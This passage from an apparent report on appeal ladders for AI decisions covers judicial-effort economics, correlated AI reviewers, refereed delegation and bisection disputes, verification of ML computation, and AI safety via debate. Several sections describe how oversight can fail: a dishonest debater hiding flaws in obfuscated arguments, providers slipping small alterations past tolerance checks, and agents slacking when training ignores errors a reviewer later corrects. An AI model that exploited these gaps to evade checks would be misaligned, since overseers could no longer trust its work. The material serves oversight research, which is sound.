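The effect can be large enough to make the final decisions worse. Suppose αh is 100, careful work costs the judge 10 and leads to mistakes in 5 percent of cases, and careless work costs nothing and leads to mistakes in 20 percent. Without appeals, she works carefully, because her average total cost per case is 15 rather than 20. Now suppose an appeals court corrects 70 percent of mistakes and each reversal costs her 20. A mistake then costs her 44 on average, so she works carelessly, at a total cost of 8.8 rather than 12.2. After appeals, 6 percent of verdicts are wrong, up from 5 percent without an appeals court. If a reversal costs her 150 instead, she stays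 careful and only 1.5 percent are wrong.

The model is about criminal courts, so the full result also depends on how appeals affect crime. The published version, by Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017), predicts that the judge will make less effort when she cares more about errors than about her reputation, few potential offenders gain much from crime, and her effort does more to prevent wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions.

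Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, replied that the result rests on the assumptions that nobody appeals a correct verdict and that the appeals court is equally accurate however well the trial judge did her work. But appeals courts often rely on facts the trial judge gathered. If the losing side always appeals, the final outcome depends only on how accurate the higher court is, so a judge who cares about outcomes will work hard if her work makes that court more accurate. Feess and Sarel show that if her effort improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as her own, every judge works harder once appeals exist. They expect trial judges to slack more in civil-law countries, where appeals courts reconsider the whole case, than in common-law countries, where appeals courts rely on the trial record.

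Their draft also described a planned laboratory experiment in which people would play trial judges and choose how much effort to make, with a computer as the appeals court. The published paper, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018), reports that effort increased with reputational losses, concern for correct outcomes, and a stronger link between the judge's effort and the appeals court's accuracy.

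Evidence from a real court also suggests that the threat of appeal influences judges. In *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, Berlemann and Christmann (2016) used case records from a German trial court and found that facts visible at the start of a case could predict whether the parties would appeal. After allowing for the complexity of each case, they found that judges put less effort into cases where an appeal was unlikely. This is one court, but it suggests that an appeal ladder may improve decisions mainly for people who complain.

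Training can have the same effect on a model as a dislike of work would. Suppose the shop trains the refund agent and the second-tier model together and rewards both for the final outcome. A mistake that the second tier reliably corrects then doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training doesn't discourage it. In live use, the mistake will stand whenever the customer doesn't complain. Chopard and colleagues' formula suggests raising z. To do this, the shop can score the agent on its own decision, before any review, and penalise each reversal.

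People can also relax because a second tier exists. A developer, for example, may choose a cheaper model for the first tier. A designer can detect slack from either source by comparing the first tier's error rate before correction on the same cases in two versions of the system, one built with an upper tier and one without.

Feess and Sarel's argument is a reason to have the second tier work from the agent's record, since an agent rewarded for final outcomes would then have an incentive to record the delivery date correctly. But a reviewer that relies on the agent's record will repeat any mistakes in it. A designer can keep most of the incentive and still let the reviewer catch most mistakes by requiring the agent to cite its evidence and giving the reviewer access to the original documents.

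### A better reviewer or a larger panel

Chopard and colleagues conclude that hiring more skilled trial judges, or having more of them hear each case, might work better than adding appeals, even at a higher cost. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* reports results from an AI system that lend this some support. Removing the system's lowest tier reduced safety more than removing any other, and putting stronger models in the early tiers improved results by over 2 percent compared with less favourable arrangements.

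The argument for larger panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If each reviewer is independently right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven 98.8 percent.

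Models often fail together, however. A simple way to see the effect is to suppose that in a share ρ of cases all the reviewers give the same answer, right or wrong, and in the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then exactly ρ. With ρ = 0.6, the accuracy of the majority changes as follows:

| Reviewers, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
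|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 87.5% |
| no limit | 100% | 88.0% |

With correlated errors, no panel of these reviewers, however large, can match a single reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models from different developers settle the same 1,189 questions and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. The best model, DeepSeek V3, was right 82.42 percent of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.43 percent, a gain of one percentage point for about three times the work. All three models read the same search results, so a misleading page could mislead them all. Reviewers who gather evidence separately might share fewer mistakes.

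GenLayer, the blockchain whose validators consult AI models, uses larger panels for appeals. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, the system first picks five validators at random. One of them, the leader, proposes a result, and the others run the task on their own models and vote on whether the leader's result is equivalent to theirs. After an appeal, new validators join and vote on whether to reopen the case, much like Shavell's preliminary look. If they reopen it, the panel roughly doubles, a new leader proposes another result, and all the validators vote, including the original five. Further appeals can double the panel again.

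GenLayer cites Condorcet's theorem as the basis for this design, so the benefit depends on how independent the validators are. Its validators can run different models, which helps, but Kota's three models also came from different developers. Keeping the original validators on the panel reduces independence further. If a panel of five grows to eleven and the original five stick to a wrong answer, all six newcomers must vote against them to change the outcome. If each newcomer is independently right 80 percent of the time, that happens in only 26 percent of cases. A panel of eleven new reviewers, equally accurate and independent, would reach the right majority 98.8 percent of the time. A ladder that enlarges its panels should therefore leave out anyone who has already voted.

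Kleros, which GenLayer counts among its human-run competitors, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token. Each appeal goes to a jury of twice the previous size plus one, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen. Jurors who vote against the final outcome lose part of their stake to those who vote for it. This discourages careless voting, but it also gives each juror a reason to guess how the others will vote, which makes their errors more alike.

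### Tests of AI as a middle tier

Three experiments show how AI reviewers perform between a first decision and a human one, though none of them used challengers with bonds.

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, language models in three tiers play medical roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. One agent's request is enough to start an escalation. Another agent then reads the whole exchange and makes the final decision. The researchers compared this design with ten others on five healthcare safety benchmarks.

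Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tiered system scored 62.0 percent on medical triage, while the next-best designs scored 57.1 percent. On a red-teaming test, which uses prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, it scored 64.6 against 60.6. Its lead on a general safety benchmark was 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs. Simple majority voting scored below a single model with no special instructions on three of the five benchmarks. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback from the human tier raised the system's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 percent.

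Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five AI models with web access on 259 Polymarket bets that had been disputed and then settled under UMA's rules. The models had to decide each bet using only information from before the final decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 89.6 percent of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0 percent. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and its search version, agreed in 78.4 and 71.4 percent.

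These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, who can be wrong. The models were also only told to observe the time limit, so their web searches might have turned up later reports of the outcome. Even so, if a model like DeepSeek's ruled on disputes first, the voters would disagree with about one ruling in ten. Asking the same model several times added little. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 percent of cases.

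Wen and colleagues also tested whether four models could predict disputes from the rules of 1,098 bets, half of which people had later disputed. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues think disputes mostly come from later events and conflicting reports, which the rules can't reveal. A designer therefore can't rely on a model to identify hard questions from their wording and send them to people early, but challenges can supply the information that the wording lacks.

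Kota tested whether disagreement between models could do that job once the evidence is in. The test used 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi and took the site's official results as the correct answers. When three models voted separately, they did slightly better than the best one alone. When they read each other's reasoning and could change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, lower than any of the models scored alone. Kota attributes the fall to models that had been right but switched to the answers of confident models that were wrong. Members of an AI panel on a ladder should therefore vote before they see one another's views.

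Kota proposes letting the models settle a question only if they all agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. The models would then settle 47 percent of the questions, with 97.87 percent accuracy. On the remaining 53 percent, the weighted vote was right only about 71 percent of the time, so human review would be worthwhile there. Accuracy also varied by subject. It was above 92 percent for sports and financial questions but below 67 percent for questions about cryptocurrencies and companies, so a designer might send disputes on some subjects straight to a person.

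The three models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might settle more questions correctly. The models confidently agreed on roughly 560 questions and were wrong on about 12 of them. Since no model dissented, only a challenger or a random audit could bring those 12 to a person. Better models would reduce this weakness in the rule but not remove it.

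## Narrowing a disputed computation to one step

A reviewer usually has to be more capable than the tier below it. Disputes over a calculation are an exception, because a reviewer too weak to run a program can still find out which of two parties misreported the program's result.

In refereed delegation, the referee uses bisection to trace a disagreement about a computation to a single step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, tested a prototype for Windows programs on live cloud services.

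### Committing to intermediate states

Suppose the shop pays two cloud firms, A and B, to calculate what one marketplace seller owes for a month of refunds. The program takes 1,048,576 steps, which is 2 to the power 20. Firm A reports $41,210 and firm B reports $41,200.

The *state* of the computer running the program is the full contents of its memory after a given step, including which instruction comes next. A state can fill gigabytes, so the firms send the referee a *hash* of it instead, which is a short string, often 32 bytes long, calculated from the data. Nobody has a practical way to find two different states with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that the firms' states match, and a firm can't swap in a different state after sending its hash.

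The firms calculate the hash in layers. They hash each word of memory, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. This structure, a *Merkle tree*, lets a firm prove what a single memory location held without sending the rest. The firm sends the word and one neighbouring hash from each layer, and the referee recalculates the path to the root. For a memory of about a billion words, the proof takes 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

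### Twenty halvings and one step

The firms started from the same state and ended in different ones. The referee asks both for the hash of their state halfway through, after step 524,288. If the hashes match, the firms parted ways in the second half, and if they differ, it happened in the first half. The referee then halves the remaining stretch again. If the firms agree up to step 700,000 and differ from then on, the search runs as follows:

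| Round | Hashes compared after step | Result | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 65,536 |
| 5 | 688,128 | match | 32,768 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | differ | 1 |

The only step left is number 700,001, which adds a $180 refund to a running total of $2,460. Firm B says the new total is $2,640, and firm A says it is $2,650.

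*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how the referee decides. The referee asks firm A for a log of every memory location the step read or changed, with a Merkle proof for each. It checks the proofs against the hash that both firms accepted for step 700,000, so firm A can't invent the old total or substitute another instruction. The referee then does the addition and uses the same proofs to calculate the hash of the new state. This hash doesn't match firm A's, so firm A loses.

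Firm A can't escape by lying during the search. The disputed stretch always begins with a state on which the firms agree and ends with one on which they don't. Whatever hash firm A sends for the midpoint, the search continues in the second half if it matches firm B's and in the first half if it doesn't. After 20 rounds, firm A has to defend one false step that starts from a correct state.

Doubling the program's length adds only one round. Nehab and Teixeira tested their version of the method on a program of 10.2 billion instructions that calculated household electricity bills. For a program of that length, 34 halvings are enough. The parties do far more work than the referee, because they have to run the program and hash its whole memory in every round.

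The referee can also save rounds by splitting the program into more than two parts. With 32 parts, the search through a million steps takes four rounds instead of 20, and each firm sends 31 intermediate hashes per round. This helps when every round has its own deadline. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the original work, adds a one-round method, which works only for a class of calculations that parallel computers can do quickly.

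### What one honest party can guarantee

An honest party wins if it makes every move on time, no matter how dishonest its opponent is. This guarantee depends on several conditions that a designer has to arrange before any dispute begins.

The program must be deterministic. If it reads the clock or draws new random numbers, two honest firms will get different results and the referee will rule against one of them. The designer can avoid this by fixing the random numbers in advance and recording outside data as part of the input.

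The parties must also agree on the starting state. If firm A used a list of refunds from 30 May and firm B used one from 31 May, their calculations differ before the first step and the search cannot start. The shop should therefore publish a hash of the program and its input when it orders the calculation.

A challenger needs the data itself, not just its hash, to work out the correct result. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger for rollups that post only hashes of their transactions and leave a committee to store the data. The committee could withhold the data from honest challengers and help a proposer post a false result that nobody can dispute.

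Finally, the honest party needs enough money and computing power to make every move, because a party that misses a deadline loses. Capretto and colleagues also note that winning doesn't prove the winner right, since a player can make mistakes or lose on purpose. Suppose firm A secretly owns a third firm, which claims the correct $41,200 and then deliberately loses to firm A. If the referee then accepted firm A's $41,210, firm B would never get to defend the correct answer. A ladder should therefore reject the loser's defence but let everyone else dispute the winner's result.

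The referee's program must be correct too. Capretto and colleagues designed games for checking transaction data and used the proof checker Lean to prove that honest players win them. In 2025 they knew of no such proof for the more general games that rollups use.

### Using a blockchain as the referee

Optimistic rollups process transactions outside Ethereum, where computation is expensive, and use Ethereum to settle disputes about the results. They post the transactions, or hashes of them, to Ethereum with a claim about the resulting state. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide to its dispute protocol, a claim becomes final after 6.4 days if nobody challenges it. If somebody does, the parties narrow their disagreement to one instruction, and a small program on Ethereum runs it. Ethereum therefore executes only one step of the computation, and only when someone objects.

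A single claim can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, or about 67 million, and processing one block can take up to 2⁴² steps. Hashing the state after every instruction would cost too much, as the Arbitrum Foundation explains, so Arbitrum settles coarse steps before fine ones:

| Level | What the parties commit to | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | the state after each block | 26 |
| Big steps | the state after every 2²³ instructions in the disputed block | 19 |
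| Small steps | the state after each instruction in the disputed big step | 23 |

The levels add up to 68 halvings, as many as one search through all 2⁶⁸ possible steps would take. Splitting the search into levels reduces the hashing, because the parties calculate detailed hashes only for the stretch in dispute. Opening each of the two finer levels requires a further bond.

Nehab and Teixeira measured how much time the coarse level added to a run of their electricity program. They recorded a hash every 16.8 million steps, so about 600 hashes covered the whole run. Running the program took 109 seconds without hashing and 250 seconds with it, or 163 seconds when eight processor cores shared the hashing.

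### Disputes over machine learning

The rollup method doesn't transfer easily to AI models. A rollup has to update its Merkle tree every time the program writes to memory, which is too slow for the number of writes in machine learning (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, adapts the method to neural networks. A client asks several providers to train or run the same model. If their results differ, the referee searches for the disagreement at two levels.

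For a training job, the referee first looks for the training step at which the providers diverged. Each step updates the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so the providers save only occasional checkpoints and rerun the disputed stretch to produce more. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6 percent of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, they rerun about 1 percent and store a few terabytes. These numbers are small enough for each provider to send all its checkpoint hashes at once, so the referee doesn't need to halve the disputed stretch repeatedly.

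The referee then looks inside the disputed training step, which consists of a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. The providers commit to each operation's type, inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee uses a Merkle proof or an earlier output that both accepted to determine who is right. The referee has to run the operation only if they disagree about its output. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

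The referee accepts an honest provider's result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still picks one of their wrong results.

### Honest computers that disagree

Two honest providers can get different results from the same model because computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and different processors add the parts in different orders.

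Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. In a matrix multiplication, the processor can calculate many entries of the result at once, but it must add the terms of each entry in a set sequence. The results then match bit for bit across the hardware that RepOps supports. On one data-centre processor, this made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 58 percent slower to run and 67 percent slower to train. An older, smaller processor took more than three times as long as usual to run the model and almost five times as long to train it. RepOps also worked on only one processor at a time and only with 32-bit numbers, whereas large models now run on many processors and often use shorter number formats.

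With a 58 percent slowdown, two providers together use about 3.2 times as much compute as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of correctness takes far more, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the compute of the original computation or higher. On a ladder, challengers would rerun only some decisions. If they reran one in twenty, the total would be about 1.66 times the ordinary compute. Most of the increase would come from the slower arithmetic, which the proposer has to use for every decision because any of them might be disputed.

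*TAO* avoids most of this overhead by tolerating small differences. Its developers ran models on four types of processor and recorded how far the results of each operation normally vary. A challenger can open a dispute only if a result falls outside the normal range. The required settings slowed an 8-billion-parameter language model by 0.3 percent. Finding a disputed operation took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as running the model once.

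A dishonest provider could try to change a model's answer through many small alterations that each stay within the tolerances. In *TAO*'s tests, none of these attacks succeeded against the measured ranges, but up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the language model succeeded against looser limits calculated from rounding-error theory. A committee has to apply the measured ranges by majority vote, so *TAO* depends on most of the committee being honest, whereas *Verde* needs only one honest provider.

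Small differences can also matter more when a model writes text, because a rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *TAO* proposes settling such near-ties with a rule fixed in advance. A new type of processor also needs its own measurements first, or honest providers who use it may look dishonest.

### What re-execution can settle

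These methods check only whether a given model, with given inputs and settings, produced a given output. That is useful when the operator might have cheated. The shop could advertise a capable refund agent and secretly run a cheaper one, leave the customer's delivery notice out of the agent's input, or report a refusal when the agent had approved the refund. If the shop had committed to the model and the input beforehand, rerunning the agent would expose any of these.

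In most such cases the referee could rerun the whole computation instead of using bisection, because one refund decision takes little computing. Bisection is useful when the computation is very long, such as training a model, or when the referee has very little computing power, such as a program on a blockchain.

The challenger must also be able to run the model. A customer can't do this if the shop keeps the model's weights secret, so disputes about private models need an auditor with access. If the agent looked something up on a courier's website, the record must include a copy of the page it retrieved, because the page may have changed since.

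Rerunning the model doesn't show that its inputs were true. Allen and colleagues note that technical tools can prove that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. If the courier recorded the wrong delivery date, even a correct rerun will use the wrong date.

A faithful rerun also doesn't show that the output was good, since the refund agent would repeat its counting mistake. A designer could move the counting into an ordinary program with a published rule, which anyone could check quickly. But no such program can decide whether the customer broke the wheel. Two honest people could reach an answer by different reasoning, so a referee has no shared sequence of correct states to search.

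## Using debate when the dispute turns on human judgement

Rerunning the refund agent can't show who broke the suitcase wheel, because that question calls for judgement. Debate can narrow such a question to one point, so the arbitrator at the top of the ladder doesn't have to study the whole case.

Suppose the shop's model argues that the customer broke the wheel, because the courier recorded no damage at delivery. The customer's assistant replies that the driver saw only the box. The shop's model answers that a blow hard enough to crack the wheel would have dented the box, and the assistant points to a dent in the customer's photograph. The shop's model responds that the dent is a shadow. If both sides accept that a dent would settle the dispute, the arbitrator only has to decide whether the photograph shows one.

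### What a weak judge can settle

A judge works in *polynomial time* if a question of length n takes her at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n². Without a debate, such a judge can settle questions in the class *NP*, where every true "yes" comes with a short proof she can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, showed that two debaters who argue optimally let her settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it ran. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

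One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game of limited length. Nobody could write out every line of play, but in a debate, the model that says yes plays first, the other plays second, and the judge checks who won.

This works only if both models always find the best move, so the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues tested a far simpler case, in which two agents argued over which digit a handwritten image showed and a classifier that saw only a few pixels judged the debate. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

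*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. The protocols treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that they can consult but whose workings they can't inspect. They consult it only a constant number of times, however many human judgements the full argument contains.

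### Checking one step of a long argument

*Cross-examination* in debate goes back to research at OpenAI in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues used it in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) to work out how little of a debate the judge has to read.

Researchers represent a calculation as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit, and the judge can look up the original inputs. One debater, usually called Alice, says the final output is 0, and the other, Bob, says it is 1.

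1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob accepts her record or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge looks up the output and the two inputs that Alice recorded for that gate, and checks them.

Bob wins if the gate he points to is wrong, or if it is the final gate and Alice has recorded a 1 there, which contradicts her claim that the output is 0. Otherwise Alice wins. If the true output is 0, Alice can record every gate correctly, and Bob has no error to point to. If it is 1, she must get at least one gate wrong or contradict her claim, because correct gates with correct inputs would give a 1 at the final gate.

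Pointing to one gate takes log(size) bits, where the logarithm is to base 2 and the size is the number of gates. The judge also reads three bits at the gate itself, so she reads at most

log(size) + 3

bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one bit. Bisection would need 20 rounds to find the same step, whereas Bob finds it in one move because Alice has already written out a million values.

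The main theorem extends this to every question that a debate can settle efficiently:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

Here f is a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits. Its *debate query complexity*, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to answer it correctly. O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. The ending "/poly" means the judge may also use a reference text of polynomial length, the same for all inputs of a given size.

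Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that few queries are enough by applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. If computing the verdict would take a circuit of a billion gates, the judge needs to read only 33 bits.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge in a debate can't manage with many fewer than log₂ n queries, each of which reads one bit. When she makes k queries and chooses each in light of the earlier results, there are fewer than 2ᵏ positions she could read across all possible sequences of queries. A million-bit input therefore requires at least 20 queries, and choosing at random where to look saves her at most three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit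 input, however complex the problem, but their theorem allows a multiple of that minimum. If the judge's own work takes a circuit of n³ gates, their upper bound for an input of this size is 63 queries.

### Why a query is not an hour of an expert's time

A query in these theorems is one bit that an ideal judge reads. She uses twenty of the 23 bits in the example only to find where to look, and checking an AND gate takes no skill. In the suitcase dispute, whether the photograph shows a dent is also a single bit. But the arbitrator may need ten minutes to decide, and a materials expert might want a day and the suitcase itself. The arbitrator may also have to read part of the case to understand why the dent matters.

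A designer should therefore estimate the judge's workload by multiplying the number of rulings by the time each one takes. Fifteen debates a week that each end in one 20-minute ruling take five hours of the judge's time, whether the judge reads 23 bits or 63.

The ideal judge also never makes a mistake. If an arbitrator gets one narrow point in ten wrong, about one verdict in ten will be wrong, and a dishonest debater will try to steer the dispute to the points the arbitrator finds hardest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate needs when the debaters have limited computing power or when some steps call for human values. They also don't know whether debates between real language models come close to their bound.

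### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination fails if Bob knows that Alice's answer is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call an argument with this kind of hidden flaw an *obfuscated argument*.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them with an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. He picks a range, and Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges. After a few rounds he has almost certainly picked a range with no factor in it. The judge finds no factor there and rules for Alice.

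The same thing could happen with ordinary decisions. A lending agent might justify a loan with 300 small assumptions. A challenger's model might predict that the borrower will default and still be unable to identify the wrong assumption. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

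Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument at the level a person can judge. For a large software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the efficiency of examining only one part, so in 2025 they proposed *prover-estimator debate*. In this version, Bob only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

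1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the question into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The protocol compares Bob's first probability with what his new ones imply. If his first figure was off in the direction Alice named, she gains on average and Bob loses the same amount.
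5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues with that claim from step 2.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that verdict. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice can recover what she lost earlier to a Bob who lied consistently.

Suppose Bob gives the main claim a 90 percent chance, and it holds only if three smaller claims all hold. If he then gives each of the three an independent 80 percent chance, he implies a 51 percent chance for the main claim. If Alice had said his first figure was too high, she gains 0.39 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round.

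In the prime-number example, Bob can say that the number isn't prime and give each of the ten ranges a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. Whichever range Alice picks, his figure is probably off by only 10 percentage points and, after another round, by only one point. Alice can't find the factor either, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

### When small doubts add up

Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If a claim depends on 99 smaller claims and he gives each a 99 percent chance of being true, independent of the others, he implies only a 37 percent chance for the whole. Alice would struggle to gain much from any one of his figures, because each is off by only one percentage point.

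The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of changing. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and 60 out of 90 do. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. For that to be certain, each of the 60 would need at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 99 of its claims, a single error overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 99.

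If Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every smaller claim in it, she wins against any Bob. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. Some true answers have no stable argument, and the protocol rejects these because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

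Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Alice's guaranteed average gain is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument, so it is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. The last round alone can be worth up to 1, so ordinary variation in rewards could easily make such a gain hard to detect during training.

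### Picking claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states an answer to each. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is more sensitive than the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process with that claim. At the lowest level, a person judges the one remaining claim.

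Suppose Alice's claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least a quarter of those she counts as support must be wrong or misdescribed. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad paper by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol doesn't let her rely on such a narrow margin.

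At each level Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim, so one run with d levels catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. To catch lies reliably, the debaters have to repeat the run many times, and each run can end in a human ruling:

| Sensitivity limit ρ | Levels d | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
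| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

An argument with three levels and 99 claims at each split has 970,299 claims at the bottom, so 191 rulings are far fewer than one for each of those claims, but still a lot for one disputed refund.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. Its guarantee covers each question, whereas the older protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's in a potentially complicated way, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

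They also prove that the number of rulings can't fall much further. Any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find the flaw in such an argument. They assume the checker can see the whole argument but doesn't know where the flaw is. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one query, but its debaters have to work through every claim at the bottom of the argument.

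Some problems may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes proofs by a single AI system for calculations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong.

### What experiments with judges have found

Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge who can't see all the evidence. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help human judges answer reading-comprehension questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that Michael and colleagues (2023) got good results with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between language models helped too. In both the Michael and Khan studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so some of the benefit may have come from the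 passages they quoted.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues widened the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each, with language models as judges. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On tasks without a hidden text, such as maths and coding, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. When the AI could choose which answer to argue for, judges believed a consultant as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice.

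More recent work includes larger tests with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 decisions by people about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference. When several judges' answers were combined in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

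These gains are real, but a single human judge was still far from reliable, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. A designer who wants a model to judge debates in a middle tier should first test that model with and without the debate.

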